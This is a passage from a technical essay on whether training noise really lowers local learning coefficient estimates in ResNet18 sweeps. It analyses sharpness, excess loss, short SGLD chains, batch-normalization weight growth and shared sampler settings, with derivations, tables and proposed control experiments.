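| 1 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

In the middle row, the limit rises with momentum and then falls. A sweep at one intermediate batch size could therefore show sharpness rising, falling, or rising and then falling.

Lau and colleagues ran their momentum sweep only at a batch size of 512. Andreyev and colleagues class that size as intermediate for 8,000 training images, but it is probably closer to the small-batch end for the 50,000 images in the ResNet18 sweep, because Andreyev and Beneventano found that the transition occurs at larger batch sizes when the training set is larger. Sharpness may well have fallen along with the LLC estimate, but it could also have risen over the lower momentum values. The sweep can't show whether momentum lowers the LLC estimate at other batch sizes, including very large ones.

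### How the LLC and sharpness can part

The simplest examples have one parameter. The table gives the width of the region in which the loss is below each tolerance:

| Loss | Curvature at 0 | LLC | Width at 10⁻⁴ | Width at 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100w² | 200 | 1/2 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.01w² | 0.02 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

As in the earlier examples, the two bowls have the same LLC despite their different curvatures. The last two losses have equally wide regions at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and their widths differ only at the stricter tolerance. An ideal sampler would recover the same LLC for both bowls, but a short chain can give a lower estimate for the flatter one.

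With two parameters, the sharper solution can have the lower LLC. The loss 100w₁² does not depend on w₂, so its LLC is 1/2, and its largest Hessian eigenvalue is 200. The loss 0.01w₁² + 0.01w₂² has an LLC of 1 and a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 0.02.

A stability limit can change sharpness without changing the LLC, as a network with two weights, a and b, shows. The network multiplies its input by ab, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every solution with ab = 1 computes the same function and has an LLC of 1/2, because the loss rises only when the product changes. The sharpness at these solutions is the Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue, a² + b², as in a similar example from Andreyev and Beneventano. It is 2 when a and b are both 1, but about 100 when a is 10 and b is 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle at the second solution, because its sharpness exceeds the stability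 limit of 20. A higher learning rate forces the two weights closer in magnitude, which lowers the sharpness.

In larger networks too, the stability limit constrains only the largest curvature. Lowering that curvature from 200 to 131 doesn't make any direction flat, so the sharpness results alone don't predict a lower LLC. Sharpness and the LLC would fall together if solutions that satisfy a stricter limit also tend to have fewer curved directions, for example because some of their neurons are inactive.

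### Studies that measured both

Saghir and colleagues compared natural gradient descent with SGD and also measured the Hessian trace of the same networks. Both the trace and the LLC estimate were higher under natural gradient descent, so the trace alone would have ranked the two optimizers the same way.

Over the course of training, however, the LLC estimates levelled off under both optimizers while the traces kept falling. This would be expected if the curved directions were becoming flatter without disappearing, as can happen when a classifier grows more confident. It also suggests that the LLC estimates were not simply tracking the trace. But the comparison used the same nominal learning rate for both optimizers, so it provides little evidence about how noise affects either measure.

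*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* also tracks both measures. It estimates the trace by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which avoids building the full matrix. The same method would be computationally feasible for the ResNet18 endpoints, for which Lau and colleagues did not report sharpness.

### A test at fixed sharpness

To show that noise lowers the LLC at fixed sharpness, an experiment would need endpoints with different noise scales but the same sharpness and an equally good fit to the data. One could get them by lowering the learning rate, which raises the stability limit, and shrinking the batch to bring the sharpness back down.

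If the gap below 2/η is proportional to η/B, the convolutional network that Liao and colleagues trained should have a largest eigenvalue of about 196 at a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 1,000. A learning rate of 0.008 with a batch size of 53 should give the same value at fifteen times the noise scale, though the second run would need 25% more steps to cover the same training distance. These settings are rough because the power law isn't reliable, so the experimenter would have to adjust the batch size until the measured eigenvalues matched.

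Networks with the same largest Hessian eigenvalue can still differ in the others, so the comparison should also match the traces, and preferably the whole distribution of eigenvalues. If the noisier runs then had lower LLC estimates across many initializations and several sampler settings, that would be evidence that noise increases degeneracy beyond its effect on sharpness. If runs with the same sharpness also had the same LLC estimates, the LLC pattern would add little to the older finding about sharpness.

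Sharpness and the LLC have to be measured at the same parameters. Cutting the learning rate before estimating the LLC would reduce the noise at the endpoint, but it would also raise the stability limit and could let the curvature grow again. In Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments, the largest eigenvalue rose after such a cut but stayed below that of a run that had used the smaller learning rate from the start. Sharpness measured before the cut would therefore not describe the network whose LLC is estimated afterwards.

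Varying momentum is a second test, and it doesn't require matching. With very large batches, raising the momentum at a fixed learning rate increases the noise scale but permits sharper solutions. If the largest eigenvalue rose while the LLC estimate fell, lower sharpness could not explain the fall. The runs would need equal training distance, and the effect might be small because large batches leave little gradient noise. At a batch size of 16, more momentum should lower sharpness instead, so repeating the sweep there would show whether the effect of momentum on the LLC estimate also reverses.

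## Endpoints that are not minima

Two endpoints could match in sharpness and degeneracy and still get different LLC estimates. The estimator treats the endpoint as a minimum, but SGD at a constant learning rate usually stops at a loss somewhat above the minimum. From there the sampling chain can move to points with lower loss, which lowers its average loss and makes the estimate too low. Noisier runs tend to stop further above the minimum, so this error has the same sign as the effect Lau and colleagues report.

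### How excess loss lowers the estimate

Take a single direction in which the loss is ½hx², and suppose training stops at x₀. The excess loss is then e = ½hx₀². The loss pulls the chain towards zero and the spring pulls it towards x₀, so its samples follow a Gaussian centred at x₀·γ/(nβh + γ). Averaging the loss over this Gaussian gives

λ̂ = ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) − [1 − (γ/(nβh + γ))²] · nβ · e

When nβh is much larger than γ, the first term is close to 1/2, the true LLC for one curved direction, and the second term is the error.

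In the ResNet18 sweeps, γ is 1 and nβ is about 4,621. For a curvature of 1, the centre of the Gaussian is only 1/4,622 of the way from the bottom to the endpoint, so with a long enough chain, the estimate subtracts nearly all of the excess loss. Raising γ is a poor remedy, because even a γ of 4,621 would leave three quarters of the error and halve the first term.

Summed over all directions, the drop in the estimate is nβ times the excess loss, or less if the chain stops before it reaches the minimum. With these settings, an excess loss of 0.01 lowers the estimate by about 46.

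### How far above the bottom SGD stays

The height at which SGD hovers follows from a balance between descent and noise. In the same direction, let the gradient noise have variance σ²/B. Each step of plain SGD multiplies x by 1 − ηh and adds a random kick with variance η²σ²/B. The average of x², written s, stops changing when

s = (1 − ηh)²s + η²σ²/B

For small ηh, this gives s ≈ ησ²/(2Bh), so the average excess loss, ½hs, is about ησ²/(4B). The curvature cancels because a sharper direction has smaller fluctuations but a higher loss for each one. Summing over directions and replacing η with the effective learning rate gives

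excess loss ≈ η · tr(Σ) / (4B(1 − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance of the per-example gradients, and its trace is their variance summed over all parameters. The excess loss is therefore a quarter of the noise scale times tr(Σ). When Σ equals the Hessian, this becomes the formula that Jastrzębski and colleagues used to relate loss to curvature.

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the exact formula for larger steps. When the noise and the curvature share principal directions, the exact formula multiplies each direction's contribution in the small-step formula by 1/(1 − ηh/(2(1 + μ))). Without momentum, this factor is 2 when ηh is 1 and 20 when ηh is 1.9, close to the stability limit. In simulations with one parameter, the exact formula matched the measured spread up to that limit, while the small-step formula increasingly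 underestimated it. A network training near the edge of stability may therefore hover higher above the minimum than the small-step formula predicts, at least along its sharpest directions.

The simple formula treats Σ as constant, but Liu and colleagues note that real batch noise depends on the current parameters. This noise shrinks as a network comes to fit every training example, so even a run with a high noise scale can end with almost no excess loss.

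The same error has a simple form if SGD behaves like a thermal sampler with its own inverse temperature. Write nβ_SGD for the training run's counterpart of nβ. The average excess loss is then λ/nβ_SGD, and the average estimate is

λ · (1 − nβ/nβ_SGD)

In the earlier example with two basins, nβ_SGD was 10⁶ for the quieter run and 10⁵ for the noisier one. With the ResNet18 sampler, the estimates would be about 0.5% and 5% too low, respectively. A training run at the same temperature as the sampler would give an average estimate of zero, whatever the true LLC.

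### The size of the error in the ResNet18 sweeps

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Lau and colleagues apply the excess-loss formula to the ResNet18 sweeps, so the numbers below are new calculations. They use a batch size of 512 and, in every run, an illustrative value of 1,000 for tr(Σ).

| Learning rate | Momentum | Noise scale (×10⁻⁵) | Excess loss | Reduction in LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
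| 0.005 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.8 | 0.024 | 113 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 19.5 | 0.049 | 226 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 39.1 | 0.098 | 451 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 97.7 | 0.244 | 1,128 |

When tr(Σ) is constant, the error is proportional to the noise scale, so about half of the spurious fall in the estimates across the learning-rate sweep would come from the last doubling, from 0.1 to 0.2. If the estimates instead fell by a similar amount with each doubling, excess loss of this kind would be a poor explanation.

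A gap of 1,000 between two settings would require their excess losses to differ by about 0.22. The training loss limits this difference, because cross-entropy is never negative and so the excess loss can't exceed the training loss, whatever the value of tr(Σ). The last row of the table, for example, would require a training loss of at least 0.244, but the loss axis for the momentum sweep ends at 0.15. On these assumptions, tr(Σ) must have been smaller than 1,000 in that run.

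The highest marks on the loss axes give a rough ceiling on the error in each sweep:

| Sweep | Top of training-loss axis | Largest reduction at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, no momentum | 0.8 | 3,700 |
| Batch size, no momentum | 1.25 | 5,800 |
| Momentum | 0.15 | 690 |
| Learning rate, momentum 0.9 | 0.3 | 1,400 |
| Batch size, momentum 0.9 | 0.5 | 2,300 |

The highest losses probably come from early checkpoints, because most of the curves reach zero. A loss of 0.02 could easily look like zero on an axis that extends to 1.25, but it would lower the estimate by only 92. For the runs that reach zero, excess loss is therefore far too small to explain a gap of 1,000. In the momentum sweep, it could not explain such a gap at any checkpoint.

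Runs that still had a visible loss at the end of training need more care. In the learning-rate sweep, these are most likely to be those with low learning rates, which trained over the shortest distance. Excess loss would lower their estimates and hide part of the reported effect. In the batch-size sweeps, the smallest batches have the most noise and the fewest passes through the data, so this error could exaggerate the effect.

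The repeats with momentum 0.9 are the most at risk of ending away from a minimum. With a batch size of 16, the noise scale is 0.00625, and a tr(Σ) of only 140 would give an excess loss of 0.22. The loss axis for that sweep extends to 0.5, so the plotted range doesn't rule out an excess loss that large.

With the original results, one could check directly whether excess loss explains a gap between two settings' LLC estimates. For each endpoint, one could report a range from the estimate to the estimate plus nβ times the training loss. In a quadratic basin, the estimate from the bottom lies within this range. Suppose two settings gave estimates of 3,000 and 4,000, with training losses of 0.01 and 0.001. The ranges would be 3,000 to 3,046 and 4,000 to 4,005, so excess loss couldn't explain the gap.

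The estimator did well in tests on deep linear networks, but Lau and colleagues generated the training targets from a known network with no added noise, so SGD can settle at a minimum of the loss. The tests therefore don't show whether the estimator works when SGD keeps fluctuating.

### Negative estimates

The true LLC is always positive, so a negative estimate must be wrong. Lau and colleagues say the endpoint may not be near a minimum, or the sampling chain may have moved from a minimum into a region of lower loss. Smaller or fewer sampler steps can prevent that movement, but the chain may then explore too little of the neighbourhood. Strengthening the pull back towards the endpoint can also help, but if the pull is much stronger than the gradient, the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss.

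They report that the negative estimates they removed from the ResNet18 sweeps were too rare to change the curves. Removing them doesn't correct the positive estimates that the same error has lowered. If negative estimates were more common in noisier runs, removing them would raise the average for those runs and weaken the reported trend.

Cai shows how a slope alone can produce a negative estimate. Suppose the loss near the endpoint is a straight slope with gradient g and no curvature. The centre of the samples moves downhill by nβ‖g‖/γ, where the spring balances the slope, and the estimate is

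λ̂ = −(nβ)² · ‖g‖² / γ

With nβ at 4,621, a gradient of length 0.01 gives an estimate of −2,135 when γ is 1 and −21 when γ is 100. A real loss would curve long before the chain had moved the 46 units that the first case requires, so these numbers don't predict the error for ResNet18. The calculation still shows that the estimate can depend heavily on the spring strength γ away from a minimum.

Cai also measured the effect in five small ReLU networks trained on MNIST with plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 64. With nβ set to 10,000, the average estimate was −15,513 before training and −3,161 after one pass through the data. It became positive between the eighth and ninth passes. The estimate of −3,161 means that the sampler was in effect continuing the training, since the average loss along the chain was 0.32 below the starting network's loss of 0.79.

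A positive estimate can still contain a large error. After 40 passes, the average estimate was 253 and the training loss was 0.070, so excess loss could have lowered the estimate by as much as 696. After 100 passes, the estimate was 373 and the loss was 0.016, which limits the error to 163. A drop in excess loss could therefore account for the whole rise of about 120 between these checkpoints, even if the true LLC did not increase.

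### The choice of reference loss

The endpoint's own loss may be the wrong one to subtract. Cai compared three choices of reference loss using the same chains: the loss at the checkpoint, the lowest loss recorded along the chain, and the lowest loss recorded along a chain from the fully trained network. The last two columns of the table show averages over the five networks for two estimators that need no reference loss.

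| Passes | Checkpoint loss | Lowest on chain | Lowest on final chain | Uncorrected variance | SIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

The estimate rises over both intervals when the checkpoint loss is the reference, but falls over both with either of the other two references. The average loss along the chain is the same in all three cases, so the disagreement comes entirely from the reference subtracted from it.

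Neither alternative reliably measures the loss at the bottom of the basin. In a network with many parameters, the random kicks can keep the chain well above the bottom. After 100 passes, the lowest loss recorded along the chain was about 0.045, compared with 0.016 at the checkpoint. If the reference comes from the final network, the measured local rise in loss also includes the improvement from all later training.

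In a noise sweep, the ranking of two learning rates could therefore depend on the reference if their endpoints differ enough in excess loss. The choice of reference matters little when all the training losses are close to zero.

### An estimator based on variance

Another approach is to measure how much the loss varies along the chain instead of how far it rises. In the gamma distribution used earlier to derive the estimator, the rise in loss has mean λ/(nβ) and variance λ/(nβ)². The LLC can therefore also be estimated as

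λ̂ = (nβ)² · Var[L(w)]

Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, so this formula needs no reference loss. Toru Imai proposed it in 2019 and proved that it converges to the learning coefficient under the assumptions of singular learning theory.

Applying the formula to batches creates a new problem, because the loss varies from batch to batch even when the parameters are fixed. Cai corrects for this with the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE). At each sampled point, SIVE evaluates the network on many separate batches, measures how much the loss varies between them and subtracts that variation's contribution. The MNIST experiments used 512 batches of 64 images at each point. After 40 passes, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance.

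The correction works well on a simple test. For the loss u², whose LLC is 1/2, the uncorrected variance gave 6.83 and SIVE gave 0.58. Most of the remaining difference comes from the sampler's finite step size, which raises the expected estimate to 0.55.

The variance formula largely avoids the excess-loss error in curved directions. With the ResNet18 sampler settings, its error for a direction with curvature 1 and an excess loss of 0.01 would be about 0.000004 once the chain had settled, compared with 46 for the usual estimator. On a straight slope, however, it gives +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is as large as the usual estimator's error but has the opposite sign.

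This difference suggests a test for the ResNet18 endpoints. A slope lowers the usual estimate and raises the variance estimate, so if both estimates fell as training noise increased, a leftover slope would be an unlikely explanation for the drop. Cai trained all five MNIST networks with the same learning rate and batch size, so those results don't show how the two estimates change with training noise.

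SIVE also depends strongly on localization. Cai made the width of the region the spring allows proportional to the typical size of the network's weights, then varied it from half to four times the standard width. After 100 passes, the average result was 70 at the narrowest width and 894 at the widest. In a noise sweep, a rule like this would give networks with larger weights a looser spring, so differences in weight size could look like differences in degeneracy. Using the same absolute width for every run would remove that source of variation, but the results would still depend on the width chosen.

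In all five networks at the standard width, SIVE fell until between passes 37 and 49, then rose by 28% to 39% by pass 100. This rise may not reflect curvature, because it remained in only two of the networks when Cai subtracted the part of the loss that changed linearly along each chain. Cai therefore presents SIVE as a diagnostic at a stated scale rather than a direct measurement of the LLC.

### Minima of which loss

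The theory strictly requires the endpoint to be a minimum of the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole distribution of examples. Even an endpoint with no excess training loss may not meet this requirement. Chen and Murfet (2025) don't expect trained language models to reach such a minimum, which makes it surprising that LLC estimation works on these models at all (*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*).

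Their explanation is that the estimator barely responds to weak patterns in the data. They break the distribution of text into patterns of different strengths, called modes, and remove the weakest. They prove that if this hardly changes the model's gradients and log-probabilities, it also hardly changes the LLC estimate. The estimate then describes a simplified loss based only on the stronger patterns. A network that has learned those patterns may be close to a minimum of the simplified loss, even if it is not at a minimum of the full loss.

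This argument does little to rule out problems from excess loss in the ResNet18 sweeps. The proof requires the curvature to be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 for the sampler settings that Chen and Murfet use on a large language model but about 0.0002 for the ResNet18 settings. The argument also concerns patterns the network has not learned, whereas SGD noise can keep a network fluctuating around a solution for patterns it has learned.

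### Controls for unconverged endpoints

The most familiar control is to decay the learning rate to zero before estimating the LLC. Over a further training distance T, excess loss in a direction with curvature h is multiplied by e^(−2hT), until it reaches the level set by the new learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, 3,000 more steps would remove more than 99% of the old excess loss where the curvature is 1, but the same reduction would take 300,000 steps where the curvature is 0.01.

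Every run should have the same final schedule, since scaling each run's decay to its original learning rate would give the noisier runs more extra training. The decay can also change the solution, because lower learning rates allow sharper solutions and the parameters may drift along the low-loss region. Estimating the LLC at several points during the decay would help separate this change from the effect of removing excess loss. If the estimate rises as the loss drops quickly, that would suggest excess loss had lowered the earlier estimate. A slow change after the loss has levelled off would suggest that the network is moving to a different solution.

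Finishing with full-batch gradient descent removes the noise from batch sampling without requiring the learning rate to reach zero. Each step takes much more computation because it uses all 50,000 images, about as many as 98 steps with a batch size of 512. The learning rate must also stay well below the stability limit, or the parameters may keep oscillating instead of settling at the minimum. In networks with batch normalization, using the full batch changes the averages used for normalization as well as the gradient.

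With cross-entropy loss, there may also be no minimum at finite weights for either method to reach, because a network that classifies every training image correctly can often lower the loss indefinitely by making its predictions more confident. The experimenter then has to stop at a chosen loss or gradient size, which should be the same for every run.

Averaging the weights from many late checkpoints takes less compute. In a quadratic basin, averaging 100 independent positions reduces the excess loss by a factor of 100. Successive SGD steps are strongly correlated, so the checkpoints need to be far enough apart to be roughly independent. The average can also be a point that training never visited, with a higher loss than the checkpoints. For the loss w₁²w₂², the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have zero loss, but their average, (½, ½), has a loss of 1/16. Averaging is therefore least reliable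 where the set of solutions bends or crosses itself, which is also where degeneracy is most interesting. After recomputing any batch-normalization averages, one should check that the averaged network has a lower loss than the checkpoints.

Another option is to compare checkpoints with equal training loss, without training the networks further. This gives every run the same upper limit on excess loss, but it doesn't guarantee equal excess loss. Of two networks with a loss of 0.05, one could be at the bottom of its basin while the other is 0.04 above the bottom of a better one. By the temperature argument, noisier runs should favour basins with a slightly higher minimum, so matching on loss could also hide part of a real effect. And because faster runs reach a given loss sooner, the matched checkpoints would usually differ in training distance.

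All of these comparisons should use the same loss function for the sampler, even if the training objectives differ. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) does this when comparing models trained with different hyperparameters. It also notes that it makes sense to interpret the estimate as the true LLC near a local minimum of that loss, so the other controls are still needed.

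## One sampler setting for differently trained networks

Two networks at exact minima with the same LLC can still get different estimates. The sampler explores sharp basins faster than flat ones, and it moves large weights proportionally less than small ones. With the same setting, it may therefore explore one network's basin thoroughly but only part of another's.

### The shared settings and the removed chains

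Lau and colleagues chose the sampler settings for each sweep in one calibration run, then kept them fixed so that the estimates would be comparable. In the learning-rate, batch-size and momentum sweeps, the step size was 2×10⁻⁷ and each chain ran for 2,500 or 3,000 steps. They don't say which network or stage of training they calibrated on.

They recommend two diagnostics for calibration. The first is the loss along the chain, which should rise and then flatten completely, since even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. The second is an acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a slower sampler that rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. SGLD accepts every step, but the probability that MALA would have accepted each one can still be calculated, and they recommend an average of 0.90 to 0.95. They also advise increasing the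 step size when acceptance is too low, which looks reversed because larger steps cause more numerical error.

A good diagnostic result for one network doesn't guarantee a good one for another. When Lau and colleagues used the same step size for many deep linear networks of similar size, the acceptance probabilities varied, and they warn that low acceptance probabilities may indicate poor estimates. For the ResNet18 sweeps, they report neither diagnostic for the individual settings.

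Lau and colleagues say they removed too few negative estimates and divergent chains to change the curves, but they give no counts. With five runs per setting, removing one can change the average substantially. If four estimates are near 4,000 and the fifth is −2,000, removing the fifth raises the average from 2,800 to 4,000. Counts for each setting would show whether the removals clustered at one end of a sweep.

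The chains may have diverged because, as Hitchcock and Hoogland describe, the gradient in models with degenerate solutions can grow faster than linearly with distance, and a sampler that takes finite steps can then overshoot further each time. Ordinary sharpness probably wasn't the cause, because in a quadratic direction this sampler diverges only if the curvature exceeds about 4,330, and the highest value of 2/η in the learning-rate sweep is 400.

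### How far a short chain gets

To see what a chain of 3,000 steps can measure, take a single direction with loss ½hx² and start the chain at the bottom. With step size s, each step multiplies x by 1 − s(nβh + γ)/2 and adds random noise of variance s. Let t be the sampler time, which is the number of steps times the step size. For small steps, the variance V of x then follows

dV/dt = 1 − (nβh + γ)V

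Starting from V = 0, the solution is V = (1 − e^(−(nβh+γ)t)) / (nβh + γ). The average rise in loss is ½hV, and multiplying it by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the LLC estimate:

contribution = ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) · (1 − e^(−(nβh+γ)t))

Lau and colleagues don't give this formula. It is a new, idealized calculation that ignores batch noise and assumes an exactly quadratic loss.

Without the final factor, this is the equilibrium value from the excess-loss calculation, which is close to the true ½ in all but the flattest directions. The final factor measures how close the chain has come to equilibrium. In the ResNet18 sweeps, nβ is about 4,621, and 3,000 steps give a sampler time of 0.0006, so a direction with curvature 0.36 gets 63% of the way to equilibrium. In chains of 2,500 steps, a direction with curvature 0.43 gets equally far.

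| Curvature h | Contribution after 3,000 steps | Contribution at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.500 |
| 0.36 | 0.316 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.121 | 0.499 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.489 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.411 |

In directions where the curvature h is well below 0.36, the contribution to the estimate is about 1.39h, so halving the curvature halves the contribution. The estimate then measures curvature rather than degeneracy in these directions. Noisier training tends to end at lower curvature, so a short chain could produce the reported trend even if every network had the same LLC.

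Suppose two networks each have 10,000 curved directions, and no other directions affect the loss, so both have an LLC of 5,000. If every curvature is 1 in the first network and 0.25 in the second, chains of 3,000 steps end at estimates of about 4,690 for the first and 2,500 for the second. Chains of 30,000 steps end at about 5,000 and 4,990.

The spring towards the endpoint barely affects these chains. With γ = 1, it takes a sampler time of around 1, or five million steps, to have much effect. In nearly flat directions, only the length of the chain keeps the sampler local. After 3,000 steps, a weight that the loss doesn't constrain has typically moved by 0.024. In the widest layers of ResNet18, which hold most of its parameters, a common initialization gives the weights a typical size of 0.021. A perturbation this large can take the network well outside the region where a quadratic approximation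 holds, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

### What a flat loss trace rules out

An estimate of 8,000 could come from 16,000 fully explored directions, or from 11 million directions (roughly the number of parameters in ResNet18) that each have a curvature of about 0.0005. In the second case, the estimate would be almost entirely a measure of the Hessian trace.

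A flat loss trace would rule out this second case. Contributions from nearly flat directions keep growing in proportion to chain length, so the rise in loss would increase by about 10% over the last tenth of the chain. For an estimate of 8,000, the loss would rise by about another 0.17, which should be visible. If the calibration runs met the authors' standard, nearly flat directions did not supply most of the estimate for those networks.

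Even then, the estimate would depend on curvature. It would roughly count the directions with curvature above a few tenths, so lowering every curvature would remove some of them from the count.

A flat trace for one network also doesn't ensure a flat trace for another. In the example with two networks, the estimate rises over the last tenth of the chain by about 2% for the first network and about 8% for the second. Someone who calibrated on the first network, which is sharper, could accept a chain length that is too short for the second.

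The sampler's finite step size adds a smaller error in high-curvature directions. It inflates the contribution of a direction with curvature 400 by about 10%. This error also raises the estimates for sharper networks, but few directions have curvature that high, so the total effect should be small.

### Larger weights look more degenerate

With batch normalization, the estimate can also change while the true LLC stays the same. Batch normalization divides each signal by its spread over the batch, so doubling all the weights that produce the signal has almost no effect on the network's output. Moving a doubled weight by 0.02 has the same effect as moving the original by 0.01. The curvature is therefore a quarter of what it was, but the true LLC is unchanged because doubling the weights only changes the coordinates.

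The original ResNet18 design places batch normalization after every convolution, and the convolutions hold nearly all the parameters. Lau and colleagues cite that design but don't describe their implementation, so their networks probably used batch normalization. They don't mention using weight decay in the learning-rate, batch-size and momentum sweeps.

Without weight decay, noise makes such weights grow. Changing their overall scale doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to the weight vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step of plain SGD then increases the squared length of that vector by η²‖g‖², where g is the batch gradient. With or without momentum, the part due to gradient noise adds up to roughly

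growth in squared length = noise scale × training distance × tr(Σ)

where tr(Σ) is again the total variance of the per-example gradients. The growth slows as it proceeds, because tr(Σ) falls in proportion to the squared length.

Two common ways of initializing ResNet18 give the weights squared lengths of about 1,600 and 7,700. The table shows how many times larger the squared length would become by the end of training if tr(Σ) started at an illustrative value of 1,000. The curvature would fall by the same factor.

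| Run | Starting at 1,600 | Starting at 7,700 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.005, no momentum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Learning rate 0.2, no momentum | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Batch size 1,024, no momentum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Batch size 16, no momentum | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Momentum sweep, momentum 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Batch size 16, momentum 0.9 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| Learning rate 0.2, momentum 0.9 | 17 | 7.9 |

These figures leave out growth from the average gradient, and they overstate growth from noise because tr(Σ) shrinks as the network fits its training images. They suggest that weight growth is a minor concern in the batch-size sweep without momentum but a serious one in the repeats with momentum 0.9. Lau and colleagues don't report the lengths of the weight vectors, which would be easy to compute from saved networks.

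The L2 sweeps give some evidence against weight scale as the main explanation. A stronger penalty shrinks the weights, which should increase the curvature and raise a short-chain estimate, but the estimates fell. Curvature should affect these estimates more than those in the other sweeps, because Lau and colleagues used a step size of 5×10⁻⁸ and 2,000 steps. With those settings, a direction needs a curvature of about 2.2 to get 63% of the way to equilibrium. However, a poorer fit to the data could also explain why the estimates fell.

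Lau and colleagues tested whether their estimator is unaffected by rescaling, but they used a different sampler from the one they used on ResNet18. They rescaled neighbouring layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates stayed the same up to statistical error. The ordinary sampler would have needed prohibitively small steps, so they used the known factor to set a separate step size for each layer by hand. The settings they list for the ResNet18 sweeps include no such preconditioning.

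### Accuracy where the answer is known

The main evidence for the estimator's accuracy comes from deep linear networks, but the chains in those tests ran much longer relative to the curvature they had to resolve. The table applies the finite-chain formula to each experiment's settings.

| Experiment by Lau and colleagues | Steps | Curvature at which a direction is 63% equilibrated |
|---|---|---|
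| Deep linear, 1,000 to 10,000 parameters | 10,000 | 0.023 |
| Deep linear, 100,000 parameters | 50,000 | 0.003 |
| Deep linear, 1 million parameters | 50,000 | 0.006 |
| Deep linear, 10 to 100 million parameters | 50,000 | 0.014 |
| ResNet18, learning rate and momentum | 3,000 | 0.36 |
| ResNet18, batch size | 2,500 | 0.43 |
| ResNet18, L2 regularization | 2,000 | 2.2 |

The deep linear tests also used inputs between −10 and 10, which increases the curvature of the loss and helps the chain reach equilibrium. They show that SGLD can recover a learning coefficient when the chain is long enough, but not that 3,000 steps are enough for ResNet18.

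Hitchcock and Hoogland also note that the theoretical value in those tests is the lowest LLC among all the optimal solutions, while the network under test may have reached a solution with a higher LLC. An estimate that matches the theoretical value could therefore still be too low.

Their own benchmark avoids this problem by constructing solutions whose exact LLC is known. In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at typical solutions but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones, where its estimates also varied more. Larger SGLD steps didn't help much and made more chains fail. If noisier training leads to more degenerate networks, an error like this would make the fall in LLC look larger than it is.

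In larger networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland tested only the most degenerate solutions. At some step sizes, plain SGLD had an average error near zero, but a significant fraction of its chains diverged. RMSProp-SGLD, which scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradient, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly. However, it overestimated the LLC at typical solutions in the small networks. Deep linear networks lack some kinds of degeneracy that other models can have, so these error rates don't transfer directly to ResNet18.

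A smaller test shows how much a shared setting can distort comparisons. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, calculated exact coefficients for networks with only two parameters. Each network applies the same small weight matrix several times and raises the signals to a fixed power between applications. They then ran SGLD on every network with a step size of 10⁻⁵, 10,000 steps and γ = 1. For networks that square their signals, the results were:

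| Depth | True coefficient | SGLD estimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The estimates are in the right order but decrease much too steeply with depth. The true coefficient drops by a factor of 31 from depth 1 to depth 5, while the estimate drops by a factor of more than 100.

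With the depth held at 2, the estimates even rank third and fourth powers in the wrong order. The true coefficient is 0.188 for third powers and 0.150 for fourth powers, but the estimates are 0.081 and 0.093. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that SGLD is sensitive to its settings and that they tried only one, so tuning might have corrected this. The ResNet18 sweeps also used one setting for all networks, though their degeneracy is unknown and may differ.

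### One setting across optimizers

Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, tried to use one sampler setting on networks trained in different ways. A calibrated estimate for one small transformer was 116.7 ± 2.2, while settings fixed in advance gave 157 ± 57 for another transformer with a different activation function. Because the estimates come from different networks, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. But the second estimate shows how poorly a fixed setting can work, since its chains disagreed, with an R-hat of 1.30. R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to 1 when the chains agree.

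The more relevant comparison covered eighteen checkpoints with the same architecture and task, trained with different optimizers and amounts of weight decay. No shared setting gave positive, converged estimates for all of them. Shirodkar then tried three step sizes and two values of γ for each checkpoint, but the estimates for seven still failed. Five of those seven had been trained with the standard form of the Muon optimizer. Such uneven failures were probably less of a problem in the ResNet18 sweeps, where the networks differed only in their SGD settings.

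Shirodkar also found that the estimates track curvature. For seven optimizers, the study compared the SGLD estimate for one part of a transformer with a sum over directions,

½ · Σ f/(f + c)

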